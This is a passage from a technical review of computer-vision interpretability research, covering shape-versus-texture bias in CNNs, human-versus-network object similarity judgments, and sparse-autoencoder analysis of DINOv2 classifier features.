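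The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that were essentially silhouettes, so someone unsure of the answer might have matched the outline in the image to the outline on the button. This is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the cue-conflict experiment with other buttons, so their data don't show how much the icons mattered.

Kim and colleagues tested how recognisable the cues are by having 88 participants each classify 100 images, half by shape and half by texture. They measured agreement between participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. On the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People had recognised almost all of the original texture photographs, so style transfer seems to have made the textures harder to identify. This may explain some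 of the human preference for shape.

Measured shape bias also depends heavily on which labels the test allows. If a network's top three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, its answer is "rabbit", but a test without a rabbit category records "cat". For the ImageNet-trained CNNs that Kim and colleagues examined, restricting the labels raised the average share of shape answers from 4% to 20% and that of texture answers from 21% to 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape bias would be 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list. The networks follow texture more often than shape in both cases.

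Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. They chose twenty categories with distinctive cues, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. Each image presents only one cue, and the images are much easier to recognise than the earlier cue-conflict images. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this benchmark, close to no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This result shows that ResNet-50 can use either cue when it is clear, but not which cue it would favour when the two conflict, because they never appear in the same image.

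### Removing one cue at a time

Even perfect cue-conflict images would measure only cue preference, which is the cue a network follows when two cues disagree. Cue reliance is how much the network's accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue. A network can prefer texture without relying on it. Suppose that texture adds 3 to the logit of the category it indicates, shape adds 2, and the best competing label on an ordinary cat photograph has a logit of 1. "Cat" wins with a logit of 5. It still wins with 2 if texture is missing, or with 3 if shape is missing, so the network relies on neither. On an image of a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 and "cat" gets 2, so the network follows texture even though it doesn't need texture to classify ordinary photographs.

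Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers rely on shape, texture and colour by suppressing one cue at a time in 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This blurs fine detail but keeps strong edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them. They used nine squares, each about 75 pixels wide, to suppress what they called global shape. This breaks up the overall outline but leaves many parts intact. To suppress what they called local shape, they used 36 squares, each about 37 pixels wide, which also cut through parts such as ears and wheels. They removed colour by converting the photographs to grayscale.

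Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any photograph, again for 200 milliseconds, and chose a name from a written list. The table shows how much of the accuracy on the original photographs remained.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 94.8% |
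| Vision transformer trained on captioned images (CLIP) | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 98.4% |
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 99.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when shuffling broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that the cue-conflict experiment may have made this look like texture bias. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, suppressing local shape reduced accuracy more than suppressing texture did for 88% of classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebras, corn and spiders' webs, which is roughly what one would expect if the method works.

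The comparison has some weaknesses. Most of the 800 photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 had classified them with the greatest confidence. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if its category received more than half of the probability. When they used the most probable category instead, the 28% rose to 36%, which doesn't change the conclusion. A larger concern is that shuffling creates artificial edges where the squares meet. The researchers tested the effect of these edges by drawing those from an eight-by-eight shuffle onto unshuffled photographs. The basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the edges alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle, so both the edges and the shuffling itself lower the score.

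The finer shuffle may also have suppressed shape more strongly than the bilateral filter suppressed texture. On the researchers' own measures, where an untouched image scores 1, the shuffle left shape at 0.18 and the filter left texture at 0.52. The two measures are on different scales, however, so this comparison doesn't prove that the shuffle was more severe.

### Comparing equal damage

The central point of Jiang, Luo and colleagues' July 2026 reply, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, is that a network may lose more accuracy under one transformation either because it relies more on the suppressed cue or because the transformation destroys more of the information that separates the categories. Measures of edges and fine detail can't distinguish these causes. For example, moving a photograph of a cat five pixels to the side sharply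 lowers the standard shape measures, though the cat remains perfectly recognisable.

They proposed the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder the categories have become to tell apart. A fixed formula describes each image by the strength of patterns at various scales, in each colour channel and in different regions. This description uses wavelets, a standard tool of signal processing, and involves no neural network. A statistical method then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the clean photographs. In the resulting space, the researchers calculate

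*J* = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

SDI = 1 − *J*<sub>cond</sub> / *J*<sub>clean</sub>

where *J*<sub>clean</sub> is the value for the original photographs and *J*<sub>cond</sub> the value after a transformation.

Suppose, for example, that the space has one dimension, with two cats at 1 and 3 and two dogs at 5 and 7. The cats average 2, the dogs 6 and all four animals 4. Each category's average lies 2 away from the overall average, so the scatter between categories is 4 × 2² = 16. Each animal lies 1 away from its own category's average, so the scatter within categories is 4 × 1² = 4, and *J*<sub>clean</sub> is 16/4 = 4. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the dogs to 4 and 6, the scatter between categories falls to 4 while the scatter within them stays at 4. *J*<sub>cond</sub> is then 1, and the SDI is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Suppose bending the image in some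 way also gives an SDI of 0.75. If a network keeps 50% of its accuracy under the blur and 70% under the bending, someone using the index would attribute the difference to the network's reliance on what the blur removed.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes the image without creating the artificial edges that shuffling does. They applied both at many strengths to 800 photographs chosen by the earlier study's procedure, and compared results at similar SDI values. All five CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50, kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. On this evidence, the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

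The new operators may have contributed more to this reversal than the matching did. Jiang and colleagues also report results at one typical setting of each operator, without matching the damage. At these settings, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, and all of the other four CNNs except EfficientNet also did worse under blur. So for most of the networks, replacing shuffling and bilateral filtering with distortion and blur was enough to reverse the order. Isolating the effect of matching would require calculating the SDI for the shuffled and filtered images from the earlier human experiment.

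Gaussian blur also damages shape. At the typical setting, one of the two shape measures fell to 57% of its original value, so weakened contours may explain some of the accuracy the CNNs lost under blur. Bilateral filtering preserves contours better.

The index depends on handcrafted features, and an alteration that removes a lot from an image by wavelet measures can remove little that a person or a CNN uses. Jiang and colleagues tried other ways of measuring the distance between categories and found broadly similar trends, but this does not test the choice of features. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the operators, models, dataset and features. Testing people on the altered photographs, which the study did not do, would also help. If people also lost more accuracy to blur at the same SDI, the result would be stronger evidence about the index than about CNNs.

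### Which claims survive

The original observation holds up. On cue-conflict images, standard ImageNet-trained CNNs choose the texture more often than the shape, and people do the reverse. Hermann and colleagues found the same preference for texture in many other networks. The size of the difference remains uncertain because of the icons, the textured backgrounds and the effect of the permitted labels.

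Convolution itself does not make networks favour texture, as Geirhos and colleagues had already concluded in 2018 when they trained a ResNet-50 to follow shape. Hermann and colleagues achieved a similar change without repainted images. They distorted colours, added blur and noise, and stopped training on small crops, which often cut off an object's outline. With these changes and longer training, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. This time shape answers also increased, from 11.7% to 38.3%, but ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. Replacing convolution with attention in a ResNet-50 hardly changed its shape bias. Burgert and colleagues' argument that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture is therefore closer to the 2018 study than their title suggests.

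Researchers have not settled whether these networks rely more on texture or on shape when they classify ordinary photographs, because the answer has changed with the image operations used to test it. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles by the curve of a neck, wherever it appears, could therefore count as evidence for reliance on either texture or shape.

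Better evidence supports the claim that older CNNs depend heavily on small regions and much less on the whole outline. BagNets do well on ImageNet using only small squares of each image, and the basic ResNet-50 coped with images cut into nine shuffled pieces but not thirty-six. People also coped well with nine pieces, so this test doesn't show that CNNs are unusually tolerant of a broken outline. CNNs differ from people mainly in failing worse when the pieces get smaller, and modern training removes much of that difference.

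### Shape inside networks that follow texture

All these experiments compare images with answers, so they cannot show whether a network that answers "elephant" also encodes the shape of the cat. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the final convolutional layer of two CNNs to identify the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images. The probes could easily identify the shape, although the networks seldom gave it as their answer. In AlexNet, the probes identified the shape for 77.9% of images and the texture for 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing among the 16 categories. AlexNet with the same training gave the shape as its answer for only 19.3% of such images and the texture for 32.1%. In ResNet-50, the probes identified the shape for 66.2% of images and the texture for 80.9%.

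Shape was harder to read from the layers after that. In ResNet-50, the drop came at the step that averages each filter's map over the whole image, which discards the positions of the responses and so much of the information about how parts fit together. The drop in AlexNet is harder to explain. It came in the layers that combine the features into a label, which may have removed the shape information or only changed its form. Hermann and colleagues did not alter the shape information inside the networks to see whether the labels changed, so the networks may not use it even where it can be read.

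Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a network's hidden state encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They repainted photographs with different textures and compared the network's activations for pairs of images. A unit that responds similarly to the same bird in two different textures carries information about shape, while one that responds similarly to a bird and a bus in the same texture carries information about texture. From these correlations, they estimated that about 349 of the 2,048 dimensions in the last stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 encode shape and 692 encode texture. For a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture. The method divides up the dimensions in proportion to the correlations, so these figures are estimated shares and don't identify individual shape or texture units.

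The two networks hardly differed in the first three of their five stages. In the first stage, the estimates were identical, at 12.5% of dimensions for shape and 42.2% for texture. The difference appeared in the last two stages. Training that makes a network classify by shape therefore seems to leave its early features mostly unchanged and mainly change how later layers combine them.

Even a network that classifies by shape may not represent the whole shape. Islam and colleagues gave a CNN trained on repainted photographs an image of a bird, and it labeled the image correctly. They then trained a small network to mark the bird's outline from the CNN's hidden states. It recovered only part of the outline, and a version trained to label every pixel failed to mark the whole bird as "bird". A more powerful network might have recovered more, but the CNN evidently labeled the bird correctly without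 an easily readable outline of the whole animal.

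## Whether networks group objects by appearance or by meaning

A picture of a cat with elephant skin tests whether a classifier labels it "cat" or "elephant". Researchers can also test which objects a network treats as similar, without using labels. For example, a network might group a lime with a tennis ball because they look alike, or with a steak because both are food.

### The odd-one-out task

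In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one least like the other two, without being told what kind of likeness counts. *VICE* (2022) uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car, where someone might pick the flamingo because the other two are man-made. Whether two objects seem alike can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that a tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

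An image classifier can't answer an odd-one-out question, so researchers work out an answer from its hidden states. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, did this with VGG-16, the CNN that followed texture most often in the cue-conflict experiment. They took the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer for each of the three photographs. They then computed the dot product for each pair by multiplying the matching activations and adding up the products. They treated the pair with the largest dot product as belonging together and the remaining photograph as the odd one out.

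Suppose there are only two activations, one for "round and green" and one for "food". The lime has the values (3, 2), the tennis ball (3, 0) and the steak (0, 3). The dot product is 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 9 for lime and ball, 3 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 for lime and steak, and 0 for ball and steak. Lime and ball have the highest dot product, so the steak is the odd one out. If the lime were (2, 3) and the ball (2, 0), the dot product would be 4 for lime and ball and 9 for lime and steak, so the ball would be the odd one out. Both versions of the network represent the lime as green and as food, but with different activation strengths.

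The researchers chose this rule, and VGG-16 never compares two photographs. Its output layer also weights the 4,096 activations differently for each label. The simulated choices therefore show how the hidden states are arranged, but not which information in them the network uses to label an image.

### Visual, semantic and mixed dimensions

Mahner and colleagues compared VGG-16 with 4.7 million human judgments about photographs of 1,854 objects from THINGS, an image collection of everyday objects. For the network, they simulated 20 million choices using 24,102 photographs, 13 of each object.

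They then summarised each set of choices as an embedding, which gives every object a weight on each of a small number of dimensions. An algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them until they predict the choices well. For objects *i*, *j* and *k* with lists of weights *y*, the predicted probability that *i* and *j* belong together is

p(*i*, *j*) = exp(*y*<sub>i</sub> · *y*<sub>j</sub>) / [exp(*y*<sub>i</sub> · *y*<sub>j</sub>) + exp(*y*<sub>i</sub> · *y*<sub>k</sub>) + exp(*y*<sub>j</sub> · *y*<sub>k</sub>)]

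This is the softmax function applied to three dot products. The method pushes most weights to zero, since a few properties are usually enough to describe an object. It also allows no negative weights, so one dimension cannot cancel out another. It started with 150 dimensions and dropped those that mattered for very few objects, leaving 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. These dimensions captured about 83% of the variation in how similar people found pairs of objects, and 84% of the variation for the network.

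The dimensions come without names, so two experts looked at the images with large weights on each one and decided whether they shared a visual property, such as being round, green or stringy, or a semantic one, such as being food or technology. They could also call a dimension mixed, as with "green and organic", or unclear. The experts did not know which dimensions came from people. They agreed 81.86% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

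Most of the human dimensions were semantic, and few were mixed. VGG-16 had a larger share of visual and mixed dimensions, as did the four other networks the researchers checked, including one trained without labels and one trained on captioned images. Within VGG-16, the early layers were the most visual, and the second-to-last layer had the largest share of semantic dimensions. This fits the order in InceptionV1, where the layers that detect edges and curves come before those that detect dogs and cars.

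To see which dimensions affect the choices most, Mahner and colleagues removed them from the embeddings one at a time and recalculated the probabilities for 10 million triplets. The dimension that mattered most was usually semantic for people and usually visual or mixed for VGG-16. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions, so agreement on the answer is weak evidence that they group objects in the same way. The researchers removed dimensions only from the embeddings, which summarize the choices, and not from VGG-16 itself.

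### Dimensions that only look meaningful

A rater's label might not describe what a dimension responds to. To test the labels, Mahner and colleagues used linear regression to predict each dimension from VGG-16's activations, so that they could score new images. They then used Grad-CAM, a method related to saliency maps, to make heat maps of the image regions that most influenced a score. They also used an image generator to produce pictures that scored as high as possible on one dimension. Finally, they altered single properties of photographs. They turned a white toilet black, made a set of bottles more curved and changed the background behind a manhole. The results of all three checks mostly agreed with the labels.

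A direct comparison with the human dimensions revealed problems that these checks had missed. VGG-16 had a dimension whose top images were animals, but some other animal photographs scored very low on it, and cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. The matching human dimension was consistently about animals. The network's "string" dimension included objects unrelated to string, perhaps because they are thin and curved.

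The checks missed this because they mostly concern images with high scores on a dimension. The raters saw images with large weights, and the generator was used to find images with even larger ones, so neither check would reveal an animal with a low score. Geirhos and colleagues had found the same weakness in feature visualization. Altering a photograph is a better test, but a few altered photographs can't show how a dimension behaves across thousands. The experts may even have called too many of the network's dimensions semantic, because a dimension for fur and bars would also have many animals among its top images.

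### How far to trust the comparison

Only two experts and a tie-breaker, all from Mahner and colleagues' own laboratory, sorted the dimensions, so the researchers also tried to predict each dimension from a set of word meanings learned from text alone. This should work better for semantic dimensions than for visual ones. The results matched that expectation, and for the human dimensions the method separated the two kinds with up to 90% accuracy. This supports the experts' labels. It is weaker evidence about the balance between the two kinds, because the researchers left out the mixed and unclear dimensions, and on this measure people and networks showed similar biases.

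The human judgments may also involve more than vision. A person who recognises a flamingo can remember that it is a bird and use that knowledge in the task. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely heavily on appearance when they first recognise an object. In Block's terms, the experiment may compare people's thinking with something closer to perception in a network. If so, it would still show that VGG-16 is a poor model of how people judge similarity, but not that people and VGG-16 see differently.

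VGG-16 also dates from 2014. The four other networks make it unlikely that only VGG-16 tends to group objects by appearance, but they were studied much less closely.

### Close and distant categories

Labels may explain part of the difference, because ImageNet training rewards a network for distinguishing a lizard from a cucumber but not for treating a lizard as more like a fish than a cucumber. To test networks, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked 473 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three objects. Coarse triplets contained objects from broadly different categories, fine-grained triplets required distinctions within one category, and class-boundary triplets tested whether a network could identify where a category ends.

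On coarse triplets, a vision transformer trained as a classifier matched the majority of people only 36.09% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. The best network before any adjustment, DINOv2, reached 57.38%. A single person matched the majority of the others 61.92% of the time. On class-boundary triplets, classifiers and networks trained on image and text pairs scored between 81.96% and 93.67%, close to the 89.21% agreement among people. So these networks separate categories about as well as people do, but are much worse at matching people's judgments of which categories are related. The vision transformer, for instance, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

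The researchers then tried to correct this by learning a linear transformation for the image encoder of SigLIP, a network trained on image and text pairs. They chose the transformation that made the encoder's output best match human choices on THINGS. The transformed encoder predicted 61.7% of the choices, not far below the 66.67% maximum set by disagreement among people. A linear transformation can only recombine and reweight what the output already contains, so the original output already held much of the information behind human choices. Its parts needed different weights, as with the two versions of the lime.

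Muttenthaler and colleagues used the transformed encoder to generate odd-one-out answers for ImageNet photographs and trained other networks to reproduce those answers. These networks matched the majority human choice on 65.70% to 68.56% of coarse triplets. They could exceed the agreement among people because a majority choice is more predictable than one person's choice. In the networks' representations, images of lizards moved away from plants and closer to other animals. Classification accuracy with only one labeled example per class also improved in 32 of 40 tests.

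### Dimensions that many networks share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 162 vision networks. They reduced each network to 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. For each of 1,059 of the 8,100 dimensions, online participants then viewed the 64 top images and said whether the images had an object or concept in common, a similar appearance, both or neither.

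Participants could recognise no theme in 78% of the dimensions most specific to one network, compared with only 4% of the most widely shared dimensions. Of the most widely shared, 80% were semantic or mixed. This is consistent with the earlier finding that networks lean towards appearance, because the 80% covers only the most widely shared dimensions and includes mixed ones, which Mahner and colleagues (2025) counted as part of that lean. Removing a dimension specific to one network changed that network's similarities about as much as removing a shared one, so the shared dimensions do not summarise how a network groups objects.

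Mahner, Lam and colleagues also used a measure that needs no raters. They had 12 photographs of each kind of object, so they could calculate how much of a dimension's variation was between kinds rather than between photographs of the same kind. Variation between kinds made up about 78% of the total for the most widely shared tenth of dimensions and about 29% for the least shared tenth. This confirms that shared dimensions follow object categories, but the measure can't fully separate meaning from appearance, because photographs of the same kind of object usually look alike too.

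The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions also predicted human choices slightly better than the other half. Average accuracy was 42% for the first half and 37% for the second, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Whether language shifts the balance

Training with language probably shifts networks towards grouping objects by meaning, but the evidence is indirect. In the 2025 comparison, CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, still had a visual bias, but a smaller one than the other networks. The captions may be responsible, but Mahner and colleagues note that larger and more varied training data could also reduce the bias.

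The shift looks much larger in models that answer in words. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw the images, and to ChatGPT-3.5, which received only the objects' names and descriptions. They collected 4.7 million judgments for each model and derived 66 dimensions from them. Both models had more semantic dimensions than people, who leaned more towards appearance. People had separate dimensions for white, red and black, which both models lacked. The models had narrower categories than people, such as headwear and livestock, though Gemini also had some dimensions for shape, such as roundness.

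The difference in method may explain some of this reversal. Mahner and colleagues calculated VGG-16's choices from its hidden states, whereas Gemini wrote an answer and explained it. Du and colleagues tried both methods on another VLM, Qwen2-VL. The similarities from its written choices correlated with human similarities at 0.70, while those from its hidden states correlated at 0.42. The two sets correlated with each other at 0.38. These figures suggest that comparing one model's hidden states with another model's written answers can be misleading, though they don't measure the balance between appearance and meaning.

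A VLM could also give semantic answers without having a more semantic vision encoder. Once it has recognised a lizard and a fish, its language decoder can supply the fact that both are animals. Models can learn a lot of such knowledge from text alone. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used the hidden states of a text-only language model to predict people's choices about the THINGS images, with some success. Appearance is harder to learn from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues found in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that models trained only on text fail to recover the sensory and motor features of human concepts. This fits the missing colours in ChatGPT-3.5, but Gemini lacked them too, even though it was given the images.

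Newer VLMs don't automatically organise objects as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on their three kinds of triplets. Both models roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks, but did substantially worse than the networks trained to imitate human choices. Language training doesn't necessarily make a model disregard appearance, however. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to judge how similar pairs of natural objects were, and the main dimensions behind the answers corresponded closely to those of human perception.

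The best test would vary only the use of captions. Mahner, Lam and colleagues came close with nine vision transformers trained on the same collection of captioned images. Some used only the images, some learned to match images with captions, and some did both. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many of their dimensions other networks shared, but nine networks are too few to rule out a difference. The comparison also did not measure how many dimensions in each group were visual or semantic. Having raters sort these dimensions would test the effect of captions more directly.

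## Which DINOv2 features a classifier uses

DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned from images alone, so labels and captions cannot have shaped its features. Before Muttenthaler and colleagues made any adjustments, it came closer than the other networks to people's coarse odd-one-out choices. Because DINOv2 outputs vectors rather than words, researchers turn it into a classifier by freezing its weights and training a linear probe on the vectors. A probe used this way is called a head. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out which features such a head uses.

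This makes it unusually easy to see sensory features and category judgment as two separate steps. In InceptionV1, training on labels adjusted every filter, so a fur detector may exist only because fur helps to tell breeds apart. DINOv2 learns its features first, without labels, and the head then turns them into a label with a weighted sum that researchers can inspect term by term. Replacing the head with one that estimates distance leaves the features unchanged. Information that a probe can read from the features is also more likely to be information the classifier uses, because here the probe is the classifier, and the features it gives weight to affect the logits.

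In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT with a billion parameters on a large curated collection of images, then trained smaller models to imitate it. During training, a student network and a teacher network receive different crops of the same photograph, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. This output is a set of probabilities over 128,000 prototypes, which are learned vectors that act as unlabeled clusters. The student also receives images with some patches hidden and learns to predict the teacher's probabilities for those patches over another 128,000 prototypes. A further term in the objective spreads the outputs apart, which keeps the network from treating all images alike.

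DINOv2 already sorts images and patches into groups through its prototypes. The classifier head adds the human labels but may do little of the sorting.

### A dictionary for DINOv2

Fel and colleagues studied DINOv2-B, one of the smaller DINOv2 models. It represents an image with 261 tokens of 768 numbers each. Of these, 256 represent patches in a 16-by-16 grid, one is a class token, and four are registers, which are extra tokens that aren't tied to any part of the image and can hold information about the whole image. The 1.4 million ImageNet photographs produce about 365 million tokens.

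The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these tokens. If each token's hidden state is a row of a matrix *A*, the SAE looks for two other matrices whose product is close to it:

minimise ‖*A* − *ZD*‖²

subject to: *Z* ≥ 0; at most 8 non-zero entries in each row of *Z*; every row of *D* is a mixture of real activations

*D* is the dictionary, and each of its 32,000 rows is a direction in the 768-dimensional space of hidden states. Each row of *Z* lists how strongly every dictionary item is active on one token, and at most 8 of the 32,000 items are active on any patch. The double bars stand for the sum of all squared errors. A mixture is a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers formed their mixtures from 128,000 cluster centres instead of all the activations.

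A small encoder computes *Z* in a single pass instead of searching for the best combination of dictionary items. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that it may therefore return a worse combination. The finished SAE reconstructed over 88% of the variance in the hidden states. Fel and colleagues call the dictionary items "concepts", a looser use of the word than Block's, since nothing in DINOv2 uses the items for reasoning.

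### How much a concept matters to a class

The head has a list of 768 weights for each class. With these lists as the rows of a matrix *W*, the logits are *Y* = *AW*ᵀ. Replacing *A* with its reconstruction *ZD* gives

*Y* ≈ (*ZD*)*W*ᵀ = *Z*(*DW*ᵀ) = *ZW*′, where *W*′ = *DW*ᵀ

Each entry of *W*′ is the dot product of one concept's direction and one class's weights. It is how much one unit of the concept adds to that class's logit. Multiplying it by E(*Z*), the concept's average activation over all tokens, gives the concept's importance to the class. Adding up E(*Z*)*W*′ over all concepts gives the class's average logit.

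Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the dictionary has the concepts "long ears", with direction (0.6, 0.8), and "grass", with direction (1, 0). The head's weights for "rabbit" are (1, 2). One unit of long ears then adds 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 to the "rabbit" logit, and one unit of grass adds 1. If long ears are active on 5% of tokens with a strength of 4, their average activation is 0.2 and their importance is 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.44. If grass is active on half of the tokens with a strength of 2, its average activation is 1 and its importance is 1 × 1 = 1. Grass is more than twice as important because its average activation is five times as high, which outweighs its smaller effect per unit.

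Removing a concept from the reconstruction lowers the average logit by exactly the concept's importance. Several standard attribution methods therefore give this same measure when the head is linear, and Fel and colleagues cite a proof that it is optimal in that case.

However, a concept can be important in this sense without helping to choose the label. If grass adds 1 to the logit of every class, it still counts as important for "rabbit", but it doesn't change the probabilities. The calculation also leaves out the roughly 12% of the variance that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct, some of which the head may use.

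### What each task draws on

Fel and colleagues applied the measure to three heads: one for classification, one for estimating depth, and one for segmentation, which assigns each part of an image to a category such as "wall" or "sky". All three heads take their input from the same frozen network, but their most important concepts overlap little.

For segmentation, the top 50 concepts were all active along object outlines. Some responded to the edges of animal ears, others to the edges of towers or the spines of sea urchins. In the conference version of *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors. The top 50 of 32,000 concepts are not enough to show this, because a segmentation head must also classify what lies inside an outline. The category information must come either from concepts further down the list or from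 the boundary concepts themselves. A detector for the edges of ears already carries more information about the object than an InceptionV1 curve detector does.

The depth head learned from indoor scenes and placed each distance in one of 256 bins. To see which cues its top 100 concepts depend on, the researchers altered images in five ways and measured how the activations changed. They found three families of concepts:

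- Perspective concepts, which respond to converging lines, were sensitive to warping and to a filter that emphasises fine geometric patterns.
- Shadow concepts, which respond to cast shadows and soft gradients of light, were sensitive mainly to median filtering, a local smoothing that suppresses shadows.
- Concepts for changes in detail, such as the border between a sharp foreground and a blurred background, were sensitive to both blur and median filtering.

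Vision scientists know all three as cues that let people judge depth with one eye. Remarkably, a network trained on flat images without any depth measurements provides them. But the families are not fully distinct, since many concepts responded to a mixture of alterations and median filtering affected two of the three families. As in the dispute over shape and texture, an operation meant to remove one cue also damages others.

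Classification used more of the dictionary than segmentation did, and segmentation used more than depth. This may reflect the heads more than the tasks. Fel and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the ImageNet head has 1,000 lists of weights, which can point in hundreds of independent directions and so line up with many different concepts. The number of outputs can't fully explain the difference, because the depth head has 256 outputs, more than the 150 categories in the standard version of the segmentation task. But neighbouring depth bins probably need similar weights, which would give the depth head fewer independent directions than outputs. Training a head on only 150 ImageNet classes would show how much of the dictionary classification still uses with fewer outputs.

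A similar doubt applies to the finding that each task's top 100 concepts resemble each other more than random concepts do. The researchers selected these concepts for their alignment with the same head, and directions close to the same few weight vectors tend to be close to each other.

Some of DINOv2's features never reach the classifier. The classification head receives only the class token and the average of the patches, but hundreds of concepts are active only on the registers. These concepts respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, lens distortion and artistic style. A suitable probe could still detect from the registers that a photograph is blurred.

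### "Elsewhere" concepts

For many ImageNet classes, the most important concepts included not only objects and their parts but also a concept that was active almost everywhere except on the object. In a photograph of a rabbit on a lawn, it would be active on the grass and inactive on the rabbit. Fel and colleagues called these "Elsewhere" concepts. In their examples for rabbit, fox and cat, an Elsewhere concept was among the three most important for the class.

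This concept activates on the grass, but it depends on the rabbit and not just on the lawn. Covering the rabbit stopped the concept activating on the grass. A heat map of the concept's activity would not show this dependence, and would suggest that the classifier recognises rabbits by their background. The researchers instead covered random parts of a photograph and measured the concept's activation, repeating this 8,000 times for each explanation. They scored each location by the concept's average activation when that location was visible, and the rabbit scored highest. In the ViTs that Vilas and colleagues tested, by contrast, many background patches still favoured the correct label after the object was gone.

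Fel and colleagues interpret the pattern as a kind of negation, roughly that the object exists but this patch is not part of it. The 2026 version adds the possibility that the background patches carry some of the evidence for the object. Attention can copy information about a rabbit to any patch, and the SAE might then assign one dictionary item to that information on rabbit patches and another to the same information on grass.

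The difference between these readings hardly matters for the classifier, because its head averages the patches, which removes the information about which ones were active. Suppose a cat covers 64 of the 256 patches. A fur concept with a strength of 2 on those patches has an average of 0.5, while an "Elsewhere" concept with a strength of 1 on the other 192 has an average of 0.75. The head can use the 0.75 as evidence for a cat, but it can't tell from the average that the concept was inactive on the cat itself. So even if DINOv2 represents "not here", this classifier uses only "a cat is present". This would be easy to check with images where a cat fills the whole frame, since its "Elsewhere" concept should contribute almost nothing there.

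The averaging explains why a head would give such concepts weight, but not why DINOv2 has them, since researchers added the head only after training. A more plausible cause is that DINOv2 was trained to predict hidden patches, because information about the whole scene helps to predict a missing part.

"Elsewhere" concepts are hard to classify as either sensory or conceptual. The colour, texture and edges of a patch of grass don't indicate a rabbit two patches away, so these concepts aren't ordinary sensory features. They also aren't category judgments, because the head produces the label only after adding up many concepts. If a rabbit's "Elsewhere" concept were equally active for every breed, colour and pose, it would come close to representing the category explicitly, as the word "green" does for a colour. The published examples don't show whether it is. The negation reading would make the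 concept seem less like a picture, since a picture of an empty lawn doesn't single out the rabbit from everything else that is missing. The evidence-sharing reading doesn't require the concept to represent a specific absence.

Other work makes the second reading somewhat more likely. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) traced the activity of SAE features in a vision transformer back to the patches that caused it. A feature that the paper labels "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the image caused that activity. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) describes a feature for the number three that was most active on seemingly arbitrary patches. Features can thus be active far from their evidence without any sign of negation. But consistently avoiding the object is a more specific pattern that still needs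 an explanation.

### Whether another run would find the same concepts

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn substantially different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues hoped to prevent this by requiring every dictionary item to be a mixture of real activations. They took the rule from *Archetypal SAE* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, which reported that it makes dictionaries more stable.

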